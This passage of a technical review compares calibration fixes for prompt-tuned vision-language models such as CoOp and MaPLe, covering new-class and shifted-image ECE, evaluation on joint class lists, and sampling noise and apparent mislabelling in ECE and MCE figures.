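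M-PFT is more accurate on new classes than the margin and matching losses, at 75.3% compared with 74.1%. The gap widens with CoOp on other image encoders. With ViT-B/32, M-PFT is 3.8 points more accurate, and its new-class ECE is 4.70% compared with 5.82%. With a ResNet-50, it is 5 points more accurate, and its ECE is 4.96% compared with 5.46%. The recovered accuracy could explain these differences in calibration. On SigLIP, the older losses left average new-class ECE almost unchanged (4.31% to 4.30%), while M-PFT lowered it to 3.69%.

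Random variation between training runs is large enough to obscure most of the remaining differences. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' supplement, the variance of CoCoOp's new-class ECE over three runs averages 2.53 across nine datasets. If the runs and datasets vary independently, an average over those datasets and three runs has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish CoCoOp's 3.79% with M-PFT from its 3.86% with the older losses.

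The table omits dynamic outlier regularization (DOR) because neither 2026 paper tested it. Wang, Li and Wei compared it with KgCoOp's penalty, and their results for CoPrompt are typical. KgCoOp's penalty lowered new-class ECE from 5.96% to 4.99% but raised trained-class ECE from 2.60% to 4.01%. DOR lowered new-class ECE to 5.14% and raised trained-class ECE only to 2.98%. Elsewhere in the same paper, CoPrompt with DOR has a new-class ECE of 4.69%, another sign of how much results vary between runs.

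The researchers who ran each of these comparisons had also proposed one of the fixes, and their own fix usually performed best. A fair test would use the same data splits and random seeds for every fix, tune each one equally on datasets outside the test, and report accuracy and whether the model is overconfident or underconfident along with ECE. DAC and temperature scaling could share trained prompts, since they only change the logits afterwards.

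### The comparison on shifted images

Ahamed and colleagues also compared the fixes under natural shift, using MaPLe trained on ImageNet. They report an average new-class ECE of 1.95% with M-PFT, 2.55% with Sharifdeen and colleagues' losses and 2.90% without a fix. These averages appear to include ordinary ImageNet images, since adding ImageNet to Sharifdeen and colleagues' results for the four shifted sets changes the average from 2.75% to exactly 2.55% with their losses, and from 3.14% to exactly 2.90% without.

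| MaPLe with | New-class ECE (%), including ImageNet | New-class ECE (%), four shifted sets only |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 2.90 | 3.14 |
| Margin and matching losses | 2.55 | 2.75 |
| M-PFT | 1.95 | 1.4–2.4 (possible range) |
| Training-time normalization | – | 5.31 |
| Range penalty | – | 5.64 |

M-PFT is still better calibrated when only the shifted images are counted. Its ECE is 1.52% on ImageNet-V2, 2.05% on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.13% on ImageNet-R. Its average across these three sets and ImageNet-A would be below 2.5% even if its ImageNet-A value were the highest that fits the published average.

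Still, this evidence covers only one tuning method, which had little miscalibration to begin with, and the test hardly distinguishes trained from new classes. M-PFT's ECE is the same for both halves of the classes, 1.52% on V2 and 2.13% on ImageNet-R. Separate sets of classes would rarely match so exactly, so the results are best read as a single test under covariate shift.

The two range-based methods did badly here, although normalization worked well for CoOp in Murugesan and colleagues' 2024 tests. CoOp was clearly miscalibrated there, while MaPLe's calibration error here is about 3% before correction. A fix that mainly lowers confidence would help CoOp but harm MaPLe.

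### One list for trained and new classes

All these new-class results come from tests that use separate lists of class names for base and new classes, but a deployed system usually can't know in advance whether a photograph shows a base class or a new one.

Testing new and trained classes on separate lists can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a new breed logits of 28, 26 and 24 for three new breeds, the first of which is correct, and 27 and 25 for two trained breeds. On a joint list of all five, it picks the correct breed with a confidence of 0.64. Now suppose tuning lowers the logits of all the new breeds by 2 and leaves the trained ones unchanged. On a list of only the new breeds, the model still gives the correct breed a confidence of 0.87, because the differences between their logits haven't changed. On the joint list, it now wrongly picks a trained breed,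 again with a confidence of 0.64.

The standard test scores trained and new names on separate lists, so it can't detect whether tuning favours trained names over new ones. Cross-entropy training doesn't penalise this bias, since new names never appear in the loss. Two fixes with the same ECE on separate lists could therefore differ greatly on a joint list. A uniform drift of the new names away from the trained ones is harmless on separate lists but could become a main source of error on a joint one.

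DAC doesn't adjust predictions of trained classes, so it would leave the wrong answer in this example at a confidence of 0.64. Raising the logits of all the new class names by a constant could restore the correct answer, but choosing the constant would normally require labelled images from both trained and new classes.

None of the comparisons above reports results on a joint list of trained and new classes. A researcher could produce these results without retraining by testing each saved prompt with all the class names at once. They could then report accuracy and average confidence separately for images of trained and new classes, and how often the model assigns an image from one group to a class in the other.

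### Bins, small test sets and mislabelled measures

Sampling noise in ECE limits how finely these tests can rank the fixes. In a bin with n images and a true accuracy of p, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n) between confidence and accuracy. By this rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of about 4% on the new texture classes, 3% on the 1,667 new-class images of aircraft, and 0.8% on the 25,000 of ImageNet. The ECE of 3.4% that Sharifdeen and colleagues report on textures for KgCoOp with their losses may therefore include almost no real miscalibration.

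Because the methods share the same test images, some of this chance error cancels when one ECE is subtracted from another. The difference between CoOp's 12.6% and 4.8% is far too large to be noise, but the differences between fixes that all average 3.5% to 4% could be noise.

Papers often add other error measures to show that a result doesn't depend on the binning. One of these, adaptive ECE, nearly always agrees with ordinary ECE. But Sharifdeen and colleagues report an ordinary ECE of 12.13% and an adaptive ECE of 18.33% for CoOp on the new flower classes. The adaptive figure almost exactly matches the ECE that Wang and colleagues measured in 2024, so 12.13% and 18.33% probably describe different prompts.

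Maximum calibration error (MCE) is normally the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, so it can't be smaller than ECE. Yet the studies report MCEs well below their ECEs. For CoOp in 2024, the reported MCE is 3.80% and the ECE is 13.84%. The reported MCE may instead be the largest contribution of any one bin to ECE, which is the bin's gap multiplied by its share of the images. Sharifdeen and colleagues cite their lower MCE as evidence of fewer extreme errors, but if MCE was weighted this way, a bin with few images could have a very large gap and barely affect it.
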